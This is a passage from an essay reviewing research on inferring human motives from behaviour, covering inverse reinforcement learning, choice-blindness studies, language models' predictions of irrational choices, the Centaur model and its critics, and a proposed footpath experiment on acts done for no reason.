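A third experiment tested whether people name the movement as the goal because it is an inefficient way to do anything else. Tim held a star and jumped towards a box with a star on it. None of 30 viewers said jumping was his goal when he only jumped towards the box, but 10 of 30 did when he jumped towards it and then away again. With more jumps back and forth, the proportion stayed between 33% and 43%, even when he ended up closer to the box, so people weren't just responding to his lack of progress.

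Schachner and Carey explain this rule using Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer weighs how likely each explanation was beforehand and how strongly it predicted what happened. Any movement could be someone's goal, so the probability that a person is moving just for the sake of moving is spread over a huge number of possible movements. In an invented example, suppose the probability that Tim is moving just for the sake of moving is 10%, spread evenly over 1,000 possible sequences. The probability that this exact sequence is his goal is then 0.1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0001. If the probability that he is sorting balls is 5%, and someone sorting these balls would move this way half the time, the probability that he is sorting and moves this way is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, which makes sorting 250 times as likely.

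Without the balls, the best outside goal might be reaching for something invisible, which also has a probability of 5%. But someone doing that would move in this exact pattern only about one time in 1,000, so the combined probability is 0.00005. Moving for its own sake is now twice as likely as that, although its own figure is no higher than before.

This rule keeps people from concluding that everything is done for its own sake, because they accept that explanation only when a more ordinary goal fits the behaviour badly. It also relies on the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say we need. Viewers expect an agent to pursue its goals fairly efficiently, and they expect some goals more than others.

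Even young children seem to make such assumptions about curiosity. In *The price of knowledge*, by Aboody, Zhou and Jara-Ettinger, four- and five-year-olds judged that someone who had gone to more trouble to find something out wanted more strongly to know it, and that someone who turned down an easy chance to find something out must already know it. By the same reasoning, they should think the woman is more curious if she goes down the lane in the rain.

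Clarke tentatively suggests in *Goal Ascription for the A-rational* that we perceive some of other people's goals directly, much as we recognise speech sounds, rather than reasoning our way to them. One piece of evidence is that experienced tennis players respond to where a serve is going within about 127 milliseconds, which may be too fast for reasoning. If he is right, people may be unable to state some of the assumptions an AI would need from them.

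People use this rule, but it can be wrong. A stranger who followed the woman home and found no outside purpose would probably say that she wanted to walk down the lane, even if she turned only because she was restless. Schachner and Carey's question about Tim's intention may have encouraged people to name one, but viewers were willing to reject a question's premise. When asked what Tim was keeping secret, 42 of 60 said that he had no secret or that they didn't know. So people seem to prefer "for its own sake" to "for no reason". That preference would have given the right answer for many of the children who took the long way to the stickers, but the wrong one for anyone whose choice of slot machine was due to chance.

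### Asking the person

Asking the woman why she acted doesn't solve the problem in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, because her answer is also behaviour. If she says "no reason", the split on which she does everything for its own sake implies that she wanted to say it, and the reversed split implies that she would rather have said anything else. To use her answer as evidence, an observer has to assume that people usually know their motives and try to tell the truth about them.

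The first part of this assumption seems reasonable in the woman's case, since she has nothing to gain by lying. The second part is less certain. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) describe asking shoppers which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

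This doesn't prove that the shoppers' own explanations were false. A shopper who examined the pairs from left to right may honestly have thought the last one felt best. If so, she chose it for its quality as she saw it, and its position helps explain why it seemed better. But an observer who knew only her explanation would wrongly expect her to choose the same pair after someone rearranged them.

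Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) found an effect they called *choice blindness*. They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they usually explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

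These experiments support Carruthers's claim that people readily give reasons that didn't cause their actions, but they don't show that people are usually wrong about themselves. The choices were brief and mattered little, and someone running for a bus presumably knows that she wants to catch it. But a small, unplanned detour is closer to choosing a face than to running for a bus. If the woman said, when pressed, that she had been curious, an AI should treat this as a hypothesis and check it against her other walks.

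An AI that learns about people from what they write will learn some of the reasons they invent. If the shoppers had reviewed their stockings, they would have praised the material and not mentioned where the stockings were on the shelf. Written explanations are still useful because they show which motives people find plausible, and a language model may pick up those assumptions. But an AI could learn exactly how people explain one another's behaviour and repeat their mistakes.

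### Learning biases and wants together

Computer scientists call the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*. Many of their methods assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from some random errors. But *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that people sometimes demonstrate suboptimal behaviour, and that a model's list of relevant features always leaves out something those people cared about.

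Methods that infer what people value from their choices can be badly wrong about someone who keeps making the same mistake. A common version assumes that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(*value of the option*). Suppose Sam judges every night that he shouldn't pour another glass, but pours one on 18 nights out of 20. The odds are 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so a program that uses this formula will estimate that drinking is worth about 2.2 points more to him than abstaining. It will treat the two nights when he followed his own judgement as errors.

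Newer methods also try to model the mistakes. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) consider a driver who pays too little attention to ice. She drives over it because she left it out of her plan, but an observer who assumes she notices everything may think she likes driving on ice. In a simulation, the researchers tried to explain such a driver's behaviour by adding a reward for driving on ice and allowing for some random choices. Even the best fit was poor, because the original driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted one mostly crossed only the first and sometimes failed to reach her destination.

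One method works backwards from a driver's route to what she was probably paying attention to. In a test on 1,000 simulated drivers with different biases, it recovered biases about ice and traffic cones fairly well. It was less accurate for parked cars, because hitting one carried such a large penalty that a driver would usually pay attention to it whatever her bias. In a more realistic driving simulator, the method needed only about 12 minutes of driving from each agent.

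The method avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming that the observer already knows what the driver wants. An AI would have to make a similar assumption about the woman in the lane. She may have walked past the lane hundreds of times because she was only mildly curious, or because she seldom noticed it. The AI could estimate how curious she was or how often she noticed the lane if it already knew the other, but it couldn't work out both from her walks alone. Banerjee and colleagues tested their method only on simulated drivers, so they haven't shown how well it works on people.

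*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a program on many examples of behaviour, each paired with the goal behind it. The program learns to infer the goal from the behaviour without being told what mistakes the demonstrators make. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and move it to a goal position, but the demonstrations showed an arm that only reached towards the goal without picking anything up. A robot trained on the rewards that the program inferred closed about 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true rewards. Programs that simply imitated the gestures got no closer to the goal.

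The program could learn even from demonstrators who consistently reached for the wrong place, as long as the wrong place depended on the right one. If a demonstrator always reaches for the mirror image of the goal, the program can learn this from the examples and reverse the mirroring to find the goal. Examples with known goals can therefore show whether an agent is sensible or perverse, which behaviour alone can't do.

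It is hard to get examples of human behaviour in which we already know what the person wants. An experimenter can't set a person's goal the way a programmer sets a simulated robot's. In the maze of pictures, for example, an AI that took the payment as people's only goal would have learned that they are bad at mazes. Schwarzer and colleagues say that extending their method to cases where the rewards have to be estimated is an important open problem.

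People's behaviour also changes as they learn. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier methods for modelling people's mistakes assumed a fixed policy, whereas the paper treats the person as still learning. This suits the woman better, because she can't know whether she likes the lane until she has been down it. If she goes once and never returns, she may have found that she dislikes it, and it would be a mistake to average that visit with the hundreds of evenings when she walked past.

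Each of these methods replaces a crude assumption about people with a better one, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of errors. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof that when an agent can vary its actions continuously, as in steering a car, even a tiny error in the model of its behaviour can lead to a very large error in what we infer it wants. This is a worst case, and small errors may often be harmless, but a model that predicts the woman well could still be badly wrong about what she wants.

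### Looking inside the brain

Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to an observer whose only evidence is behaviour. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts Davidson's approach with that of the philosopher David Lewis. Davidson wanted to work out people's beliefs and desires from their behaviour, whereas Lewis allowed the use of all the physical facts about them, including what happens in their brains.

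Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a hand that very few others could beat, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and think from his confidence that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, yet both lead her to call.

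If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she calculated her chance of winning from the cards and called if it was above one half, or estimated it from Bob's behaviour and called if it was *below* one half. This would work only if a variable labelled "Bob's behaviour" really stood for Bob's behaviour. A brain has no such labels, so researchers have to work out what its activity stands for.

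Researchers usually infer motives from brain activity by starting with cases where the motive seems obvious. In the experiment with magic tricks, for example, the striatum responded in much the same way when curious people gambled as when hungry people gambled for food. To treat this activity as a sign of wanting, we have to assume that the hungry people wanted the food. This is still an assumption about motives, but it is much safer than guessing why someone turned into a lane.

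Such evidence could also count against the trivial splits. A brain that stored a separate reward for every act would presumably work differently from one that responded to newness in general, even if both produced the same walks. If the woman's brain responded to the lane as it does to other new places she has chosen to explore, this would favour curiosity over chance, but it wouldn't show whether she saw the lane's newness as a reason to go in.

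## How well AI models predict and explain irrational human choices

If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, an AI needs some assumptions about human motives before it can infer people's wants from how they behave. Large language models may get these assumptions from their training text, in which people constantly explain why they and others did things, although some of those explanations are invented. Several research groups have tested what the models assume, mostly with choices that people get wrong by the standards of economics.

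### Gambles and sweets

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to predict how people choose between gambles. They used 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people. In an invented example, a person chooses between a certain $5 and a 10% chance of $60. The gamble has the higher expected value (0.1 × $60 = $6), but many people would take the $5.

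When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, they mostly predicted that people would take whichever option had the higher expected value. Liu and colleagues measured this with correlations, where 1 means two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The predictions of GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, had a correlation of 0.94 with a rule that always picks the higher expected value, while people's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with people's choices, so they were partly accurate but greatly overestimated how closely people follow expected value.

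Reasoning before answering didn't help the models much. It raised the correlation between GPT-4-Turbo's predictions and people's choices from 0.60 to 0.64, but it also raised the model's average squared error from 0.14 to 0.16. This can happen because the models that reasoned gave the same answer to a given problem every time, so they in effect predicted that everyone would choose alike. Suppose 40% of people take the gamble for $60. A model that predicts everyone will take it has a squared error of 0.6² = 0.36, while a model that predicts half of them will has an error of 0.1² = 0.01. Without reasoning, GPT-4-Turbo seemed to ignore the probabilities in some problems.

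Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose. The choices it predicted for monkeys were less rational than those it predicted for people, and closer to what people had actually chosen.

The second task was to infer what someone wants from their choices. The models compared 47 choices between groups of sweets and judged which ones showed a stronger liking for a particular sweet. Someone who takes one red sweet when they could have had both a blue and a green one presumably likes red a lot, but someone who takes it when nothing else is on offer may not. GPT-4o's ranking of the 47 choices had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking in an earlier experiment. When the choices were between electric shocks, the correlation was 0.87.

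People's rankings were almost exactly what we would expect if they assumed that others choose rationally. GPT-4o interpreted choices much as people do, apparently because it made the same assumption, which is false of people who choose between gambles. This may explain why a model's account of someone's motives can sound right to a human reader even when the model predicts that person's choices badly. But the study compared the model's inferences with other people's, not with what the person choosing the sweets really liked.

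Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the gambles, so we can't tell whether a human observer would have done better than GPT-4o. An earlier study they cite found that people also overestimate how closely others follow expected value, which suggests that human observers make a milder version of the same mistake.

A model that makes this assumption about the woman in the lane would probably make the same mistake as the calculating agent about her last evening before moving.

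### Newer models and reasoning

Later studies have mostly tested how models make their own choices rather than how well they predict people's, though the two seem to be related. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the choices itself, its answers had a correlation of 0.90 with the expected value rule.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models from several families chose more consistently and came closer to maximising expected value when they reasoned before answering. The detailed results come mainly from Qwen3-4B, a small model. When choosing between a sure amount and a gamble, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value became higher, and it gave losses little more weight than gains. It still departed from rational choice by strongly preferring known odds to unknown ones, even when nothing suggested that the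 unknown odds were worse.

The researchers then tried to make the model choose as a frightened person would. People who are afraid tend to take fewer risks. When the prompt told the model to be mildly afraid, it never gambled, however good the odds were. The researchers also changed the model's internal activity in a direction associated with fear. This made it more cautious but still willing to gamble when the payoff was good enough. That is closer to how people behave, but the effect was less reliable than that of the prompt.

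The model's written reasoning also differed between the two methods. With the prompt, it reasoned calmly about what fear required, while with the internal change the reasoning itself became fearful in tone. This resembles the difference between predicting someone's behaviour from a theory of fear and re-creating the fear in oneself. The internal change came closer to human behaviour, which mildly supports simulation theorists. But the prompt may have given the model only a crude theory, since someone who knew a lot about fear would know that frightened people still accept very good bets. The experiment also gives no reason to think that the model felt anything.

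Greater capability doesn't always make a model's choices less human. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models classic questions from psychology, including this pair:

1. You have been given $1,000. Would you rather have another $500 for certain, or a 50% chance of another $1,000?
2. You have been given $2,000. Would you rather lose $500 for certain, or have a 50% chance of losing $1,000?

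People can answer two questions differently even when both offer a choice between ending up with $1,500 and having an equal chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000. Most take the certain option in one and gamble in the other. On six questions about preferences like these, Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four, while the older Claude 2 gave it to only one. On ten questions about probability and evidence, the newer model was less like a typical person. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right.

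These models date from 2023 and 2024. The questions are also famous, so a larger model may have learned the usual human answers from textbooks, which would make it look more human on these questions than on new ones. Bini and colleagues suggest another explanation, that training advanced models on human feedback makes their preferences more like people's.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, compared five models with 360 people on three standard tasks. In one, players guessed whether a coin was in a red or a blue box and chose how much to bet. People bet cautiously when six of the ten boxes were the same colour and much more when nine were. Two models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, bet about 90% of their points in both cases. In another task, players chose from four decks of cards, two of which were equally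 good in the long run. People ended up choosing those two about equally often, but each model favoured one of them. Most of the models scored higher than people, but they would be misleading stand-ins for people even in a simple choice between two equally good decks.

### Centaur

Researchers can also train a model directly on people's choices, as Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did with Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They took 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices, and wrote out each person's session as text. They trained Llama 3.1 70B, an existing language model, to predict each choice from everything that came before it. They kept the model's original parameters fixed and trained only a set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

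The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored each model by the probability it assigned to people's responses. On average, Centaur's score was equivalent to giving each response a probability of about 64%, compared with about 56% for the original Llama model and about 57% for psychological models built for particular kinds of experiment. Centaur beat these specialist models in all but one experiment.

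Centaur also did well on experiments that differed from its training data. It had learned from a game in which players choose a spaceship and then pick between aliens on the planet it takes them to, hoping for treasure. When the story was changed to one about magic carpets, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialist model did. It had learned from games with two slot machines and did well on one with three. It also predicted people's answers to logic problems better than Llama did, though its training data included no experiments on logical reasoning.

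Some of these games involve exploration, which is closer to what the woman in the lane was doing. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play a game with two slot machines by itself, it tried the less familiar machine to learn about it roughly as much as people do. Many other language models don't explore this way. But players explore slot machines to earn more points later, and the woman had nothing to earn.

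Binz and colleagues report that Centaur was 64% accurate in predicting human responses and 35% accurate in predicting those of an artificial agent. These figures come from a study in which people played four simple economic games and had to guess what another player would do. The other player was sometimes a person and sometimes a program whose choices had similar overall statistics. People in the original study were better at predicting other people than the program, and Centaur showed the same pattern when it played the part of a participant. The 64% therefore measures its accuracy at guessing human players' choices in these games, not how often it predicts people correctly in general. The result shows that a model trained on human choices can pick up a human weakness, in this case difficulty predicting a player that doesn't think like a person.

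### What Centaur learned

A model can predict well by using clues that have little to do with the task. For example, if people tend to press the same key several times in a row, a model can do fairly well by predicting that they will repeat their last choice. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raised this concern after finding that Centaur still beat the specialist models when its instructions lacked crucial information.

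Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took this further on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. In one of them, people see trees with different amounts of leaves and branches, and learn which kinds grow well in which garden. Liu and Ding changed what Centaur could read in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what each person saw and did.
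- They removed everything except the keys the person pressed.
- They kept the record but replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time, whatever else the text contained.

Centaur beat the specialist models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed, and also when it was told to answer "J". Given only the key presses, it still beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns. But they also found that it did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it was using some of the removed text.

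The test with only key presses is the strongest evidence of the three. An observer who doesn't know that the experiment is about trees can't know why anyone pressed a key, so a good score there must come from patterns in the key presses. The other two tests are weaker evidence. The record of the garden task describes each tree and the points at stake, so a person could probably work out the task from it. The record also shows that the participants often pressed keys other than J, which suggests that they weren't following the order to press J. Centaur's job was to predict their choices, so it was right to ignore it, whether or not it understood the order.

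Other critics tested whether Centaur has human limits. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that it behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment or absurd instructions, because it lacks the limits of the human mind. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed greatly from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. O'Grady (2025) reports in a *Science* news article that critics found it could recall far more digits than people can. Most people forget a long string of digits because their short-term memory is limited. A model that has to learn how many digits people usually remember may do well on ordinary lists but fail on a list unlike those in its training data.

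*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the more basic complaint that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. It points out that the same method could probably model any behaviour with enough statistical regularity, whether or not a human produced it. Centaur's 35% accuracy for the artificial player doesn't contradict this, because Centaur was trained on people's guesses about such players. If Binz and colleagues had trained it on the artificial player's own moves, it might well have predicted them.

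In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call the underlying mistake the *ascription fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that because an AI and a person produce the same output, whatever explains the person's behaviour also explains the AI's. Aeroplanes and birds both fly, but by different mechanisms. To test this on the spaceship game, Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models information about the game's structure without training them on it. These models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur had, in some cases with no significant difference.

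This makes it harder to argue that Centaur fits people's choices so well because it has learned how they think. But it doesn't show how any of the models arrive at their predictions. A model could reach the same fit by a humanlike process, so we would need evidence other than the fit to know whether it did.

Binz and colleagues partly accept this. They describe Centaur as a step towards a theory of the mind and say the next step is to turn it into one. *AI That Thinks Like Us*, from their institute, Helmholtz Munich, says they plan to study which patterns inside Centaur correspond to particular ways of making decisions. They also give an example of how a model that predicts well can help people find an explanation.

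In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, liked them. The researchers used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people count how many experts like each product and use the most reliable expert's opinion only to break a tie. This rule fitted the choices better than the rules psychologists had tried, but worse than Centaur, another language model. The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the rule did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer favourable ratings because a more reliable expert liked it.

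Suppose only the best expert likes product A, while the third and fourth best like product B. Simple counting gives A 1 point and B 2, so the suggested rule picks B. Weighting by reliability, with each expert counting half as much as the one ranked just above, gives A 1 point and B 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. If a person puts 30% of the weight on counting and 70% on reliability, A still gets 1 point and B gets 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.375 ≈ 0.86, so the person picks A. When Binz and colleagues replaced the strict rule with a combination of this kind, it fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did.

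A person can check the combination. For instance, it implies that the choice would change if we learned that the best expert was a fraud. Centaur's predictions helped the researchers find the combination, but they had to supply the explanation themselves. They could do the same with the woman's walks by looking for the evenings that a good predictor gets right and a simple curiosity model gets wrong.

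### The same choice for different reasons

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, designed a more direct test of whether models that choose as people do also do so for the same reasons. They relied on a theory by the economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues, according to which shoppers first decide what kind of purchase they are making. A jar of jam can be a treat or a staple. If it is a treat, shoppers care more about quality and less about price. In simplified form, the value of a jar to them is

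value = (quality weight × quality) − (price weight × price)

and the occasion changes the weights.

A shopper could also buy better jam as a treat by adding a fixed bonus for the fancy jar, without changing the weight she gives to quality or price. To compare this with changing the weights, suppose a fancy jam is 10 points better than the standard one and costs £2 more. On an ordinary day, two shoppers both give quality a weight of 0.1 and price a weight of 1. When they want a treat, the first shopper raises her quality weight to 0.2 and lowers her price weight to 0.5, while the second keeps her weights and adds 2 points to the overall score of anything fancy.

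| Occasion and extra price | Shopper whose weights change | Shopper who adds a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, £2 | 1 − 2 = −1, buys standard | 1 − 2 = −1, buys standard |
| Treat, £2 | 2 − 1 = +1, buys fancy | 1 − 2 + 2 = +1, buys fancy |
| Treat, £3.50 | 2 − 1.75 = +0.25, buys fancy | 1 − 3.5 + 2 = −0.5, buys standard |

At £2, nobody could tell the shoppers apart by what they buy. Raising the price shows that they had different reasons.

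Sun and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 12 language models, 100 products and about 140,000 trials. In some prompts, the purchase was a treat after a small reward, or the shopper paid with a gift card. In others, it was an ordinary purchase, or the money came from a current account. They also raised the price of the better product in steps, up to double, and separately varied its quality.

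All 12 models chose the better product more often when the prompt suggested a treat, as people do. On average, they were more than twice as likely to choose it. The theory predicts that such a prompt makes the chooser less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, but the models usually didn't show both changes. The researchers could measure these sensitivities in 10 of the models, with five types of prompt each, for a total of 50 combinations. Both changes went the predicted way in 26% of the combinations, only one did in 62%, and both went the wrong way in 12%. If the direction of each change were random, both would go the predicted way about 25% of the time.

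One type of prompt, which is especially relevant to the woman in the lane, contrasted a shopper who was exploring out of curiosity, or considering an upgrade, with one who was making a routine replacement. None of the 10 models showed both predicted changes in response. A model may therefore correctly predict that curious people are more willing to buy something better, but not how curiosity affects what they are willing to pay for it. Similarly, a model could correctly predict that a curious woman would take the lane and still be wrong about how many extra minutes would put her off.

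The models got part of the process right. If shoppers first classify a purchase as a treat or a staple, a prompt should matter most for products that could be either, and the researchers found that it did. Earlier examples also affected the models' choices. After reading eight examples of shopping for treats, a model chose the better product 74% of the time in a neutral question, compared with 49% after eight examples of practical shopping.

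When made to reason before answering, four versions of the model Qwen 3 consistently showed both predicted changes if the prompt practically told them to focus on the experience or on the practicalities. With less explicit prompts, their results were erratic.

Sun and colleagues didn't give the same questions to people, which is an important limitation of the study. They took their predictions from the theory and from earlier experiments, so some of the mismatches could be due to faults in the theory. If the theory is right about people, though, the models reach similar choices in a different way. The test is also better at showing that models and people differ than that they are similar, because a model that passed every part might still use a different process that these prompts didn't reveal.

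For these models at least, accurate prediction doesn't show understanding. When they predicted a choice correctly, they were still unreliable at predicting how it would change in other circumstances. And we wouldn't know what a shopper likes about the jam even with the right weights.

### Models that copy a bias

A model can also make humanlike mistakes just because it has read about them. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) studied loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. With nothing to read beforehand, GPT-4o gave losses about 1.09 times as much weight as gains. The figure rose to 1.79 after it read the abstract of a paper reporting strong loss aversion in people, and to 1.52 after it read the full paper, although the paper describes loss aversion as a bias. Qwen 2.5 showed a smaller effect.

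The prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, which could reasonably mean answering as the people in the paper would. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of mindless copying than the paper's title suggests. But it still shows that a model can display a human bias without having whatever causes the bias in people.

In another of their experiments, the researchers told the models that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, were worth exactly the same, and that people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. Since 28 Tenits are worth more than 26 Tanas, this doesn't show that people like Tenits better. But GPT-4o inferred every time that they do, and tended to favour Tenits in its own choices. The prompt encouraged this mistake by adding that people treat the two currencies differently. Still, the model inferred a preference from choices that gave no evidence of one, much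 as the shopping program did with the left-hand can.

### Games that people invent

Gambles and jam involve prizes or prices, but Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to play in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, the games that people make up. (This is Guy Davidson, not the philosopher.) They asked adults to invent a one-player game in a virtual child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and other toys. This produced 98 usable games, such as throwing balls into a bin or building a tower.

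The researchers translated each game by hand into a short program. Every program had one part describing how to play and another describing how to score, and some also had parts for setting up the room or ending the game. In a simple throwing game, for example, the player scores a point each time they hold a ball, the ball then moves through the air, and it finally lands in the bin. A computer can run the program on a record of what someone did in the room to calculate their score.

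Written this way, the games shared many parts. Five basic structures made up almost half of all those people used, but half of the 126 different structures appeared only once. People also relied on common sense about objects. Their games involved throwing balls and stacking blocks, but none involved stacking balls.

The researchers then built a system (not a language model) that writes new games. It first learned to tell the human games from randomly damaged versions, using 89 features such as how well the parts of a game fit together. It then made small random changes to games, kept the ones that scored best, and repeated this many times. The scoring encouraged it to find games of many kinds, including some that no participant had thought of.

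A second group of 100 people rated human and computer-written games without knowing which were which. When a computer-written game was of the same general kind as a human one, people rated the two about equally on all seven questions, including how fun, creative and humanlike they were. They rated computer-written games of kinds that no participant had invented about 1.4 points less humanlike than the human ones and 1 point less fun to play, on a five-point scale. Raters often disagreed with each other, which makes small differences hard to detect, but these differences were large enough to be clear.

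Some of the new games combined parts that made sense separately but not together, such as throwing a golf ball and then placing blocks for no apparent purpose. One game multiplied the player's score by 0.4. People make up arbitrary rules too, but the raters seem to have expected the parts of a game to share some purpose.

People also tended to find a game more fun the higher the system scored it, even though the researchers had given it no information about which games were fun. They rated its highest-scoring games as less creative, probably because these were the most typical. This is some evidence that an AI can learn what makes a pointless activity attractive to people without having any use for the activity. But the system learned from games that people had already found worth inventing, and it could recognise their usual features without any understanding of why people enjoy them.

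The study also left out the acts that are hardest to explain, because the researchers required every game to have a scoring system and excluded games that depended too much on subjective judgement. The man who steps only on dark paving stones would fit, because a program could take off a point for every light stone. These rules would exclude a child who splashes in the bath until she feels like stopping. They would also exclude the woman in the lane, unless someone invented a score for her.

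### A test for acts done for no reason

Most of these studies test departures from expected value or another standard of good choice, not acts done for no reason. Participants usually wanted money, points or a good product, and the researchers studied how well they pursued it. A model could predict every mistake people make with gambles and still be unable to tell whether someone took a detour out of curiosity, to run an errand or for no reason.

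Researchers could test this with two footpaths of equal length between two buildings. Volunteers would walk from one building to the other several times a day for a week, choosing a path each time. The researchers would secretly ask some volunteers to count the bicycles parked along the left path and to say "no reason" if anyone asked why they went that way. The other volunteers would have no errand. Some of them would be new to the left path, and the rest would know both paths well.

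An AI would see records of the first few days and each volunteer's answer to "why did you go that way?" The researchers would then change one thing, and the AI would have to predict what each person would do next. Different motives should lead to different reactions:

| Change | Counting bicycles | Curious about the left path | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left path takes 20 seconds longer | still goes left | goes left slightly less often | takes the right path |
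| The bicycles move to the right path | switches to the right path | little change | little change |
| The volunteer sees a detailed film of the left path | still goes left | goes left less often | little change |

The researchers couldn't instruct people to act for no reason, because following the instruction would then be their reason. They would have to judge whether someone had a reason from how she reacted to changes. If a tiny delay makes her switch paths and none of the other changes matters to her, she probably had no reason to prefer the left path. The AI would be scored on how well it predicts these reactions, not on how convincing its explanation is. It would lose marks if it always invented a reason, because some people have no preference, or if it believed everyone who said "no reason", because some of them were counting bicycles.

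To include whims like the woman's, the researchers could keep half of the volunteers at a desk for two hours before one of their walks and let the other half move about. If restlessness makes people leave their usual path whatever the other path is like, the volunteers kept at desks should leave it more often than those who moved about, and equally often whether the other path is new or familiar. If they leave it mainly when the other path is new, they are probably seeking novelty. The AI would have to predict which of these happens before seeing any results from that part of the experiment.

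The language model's score would mean little without comparisons, so the researchers should ask both strangers and the volunteers' friends to make the same predictions. They should also test a simple program that assumes everyone likes novelty and an AI trained only on records of people's movements. If the language model matched the friends but the movement-trained AI did much worse, the language model's success would probably come from what people have written about motives such as boredom and curiosity. If both AIs matched the friends, it would be hard to argue that an AI needs human testimony or human desires to work out what would change a person's mind about a detour.
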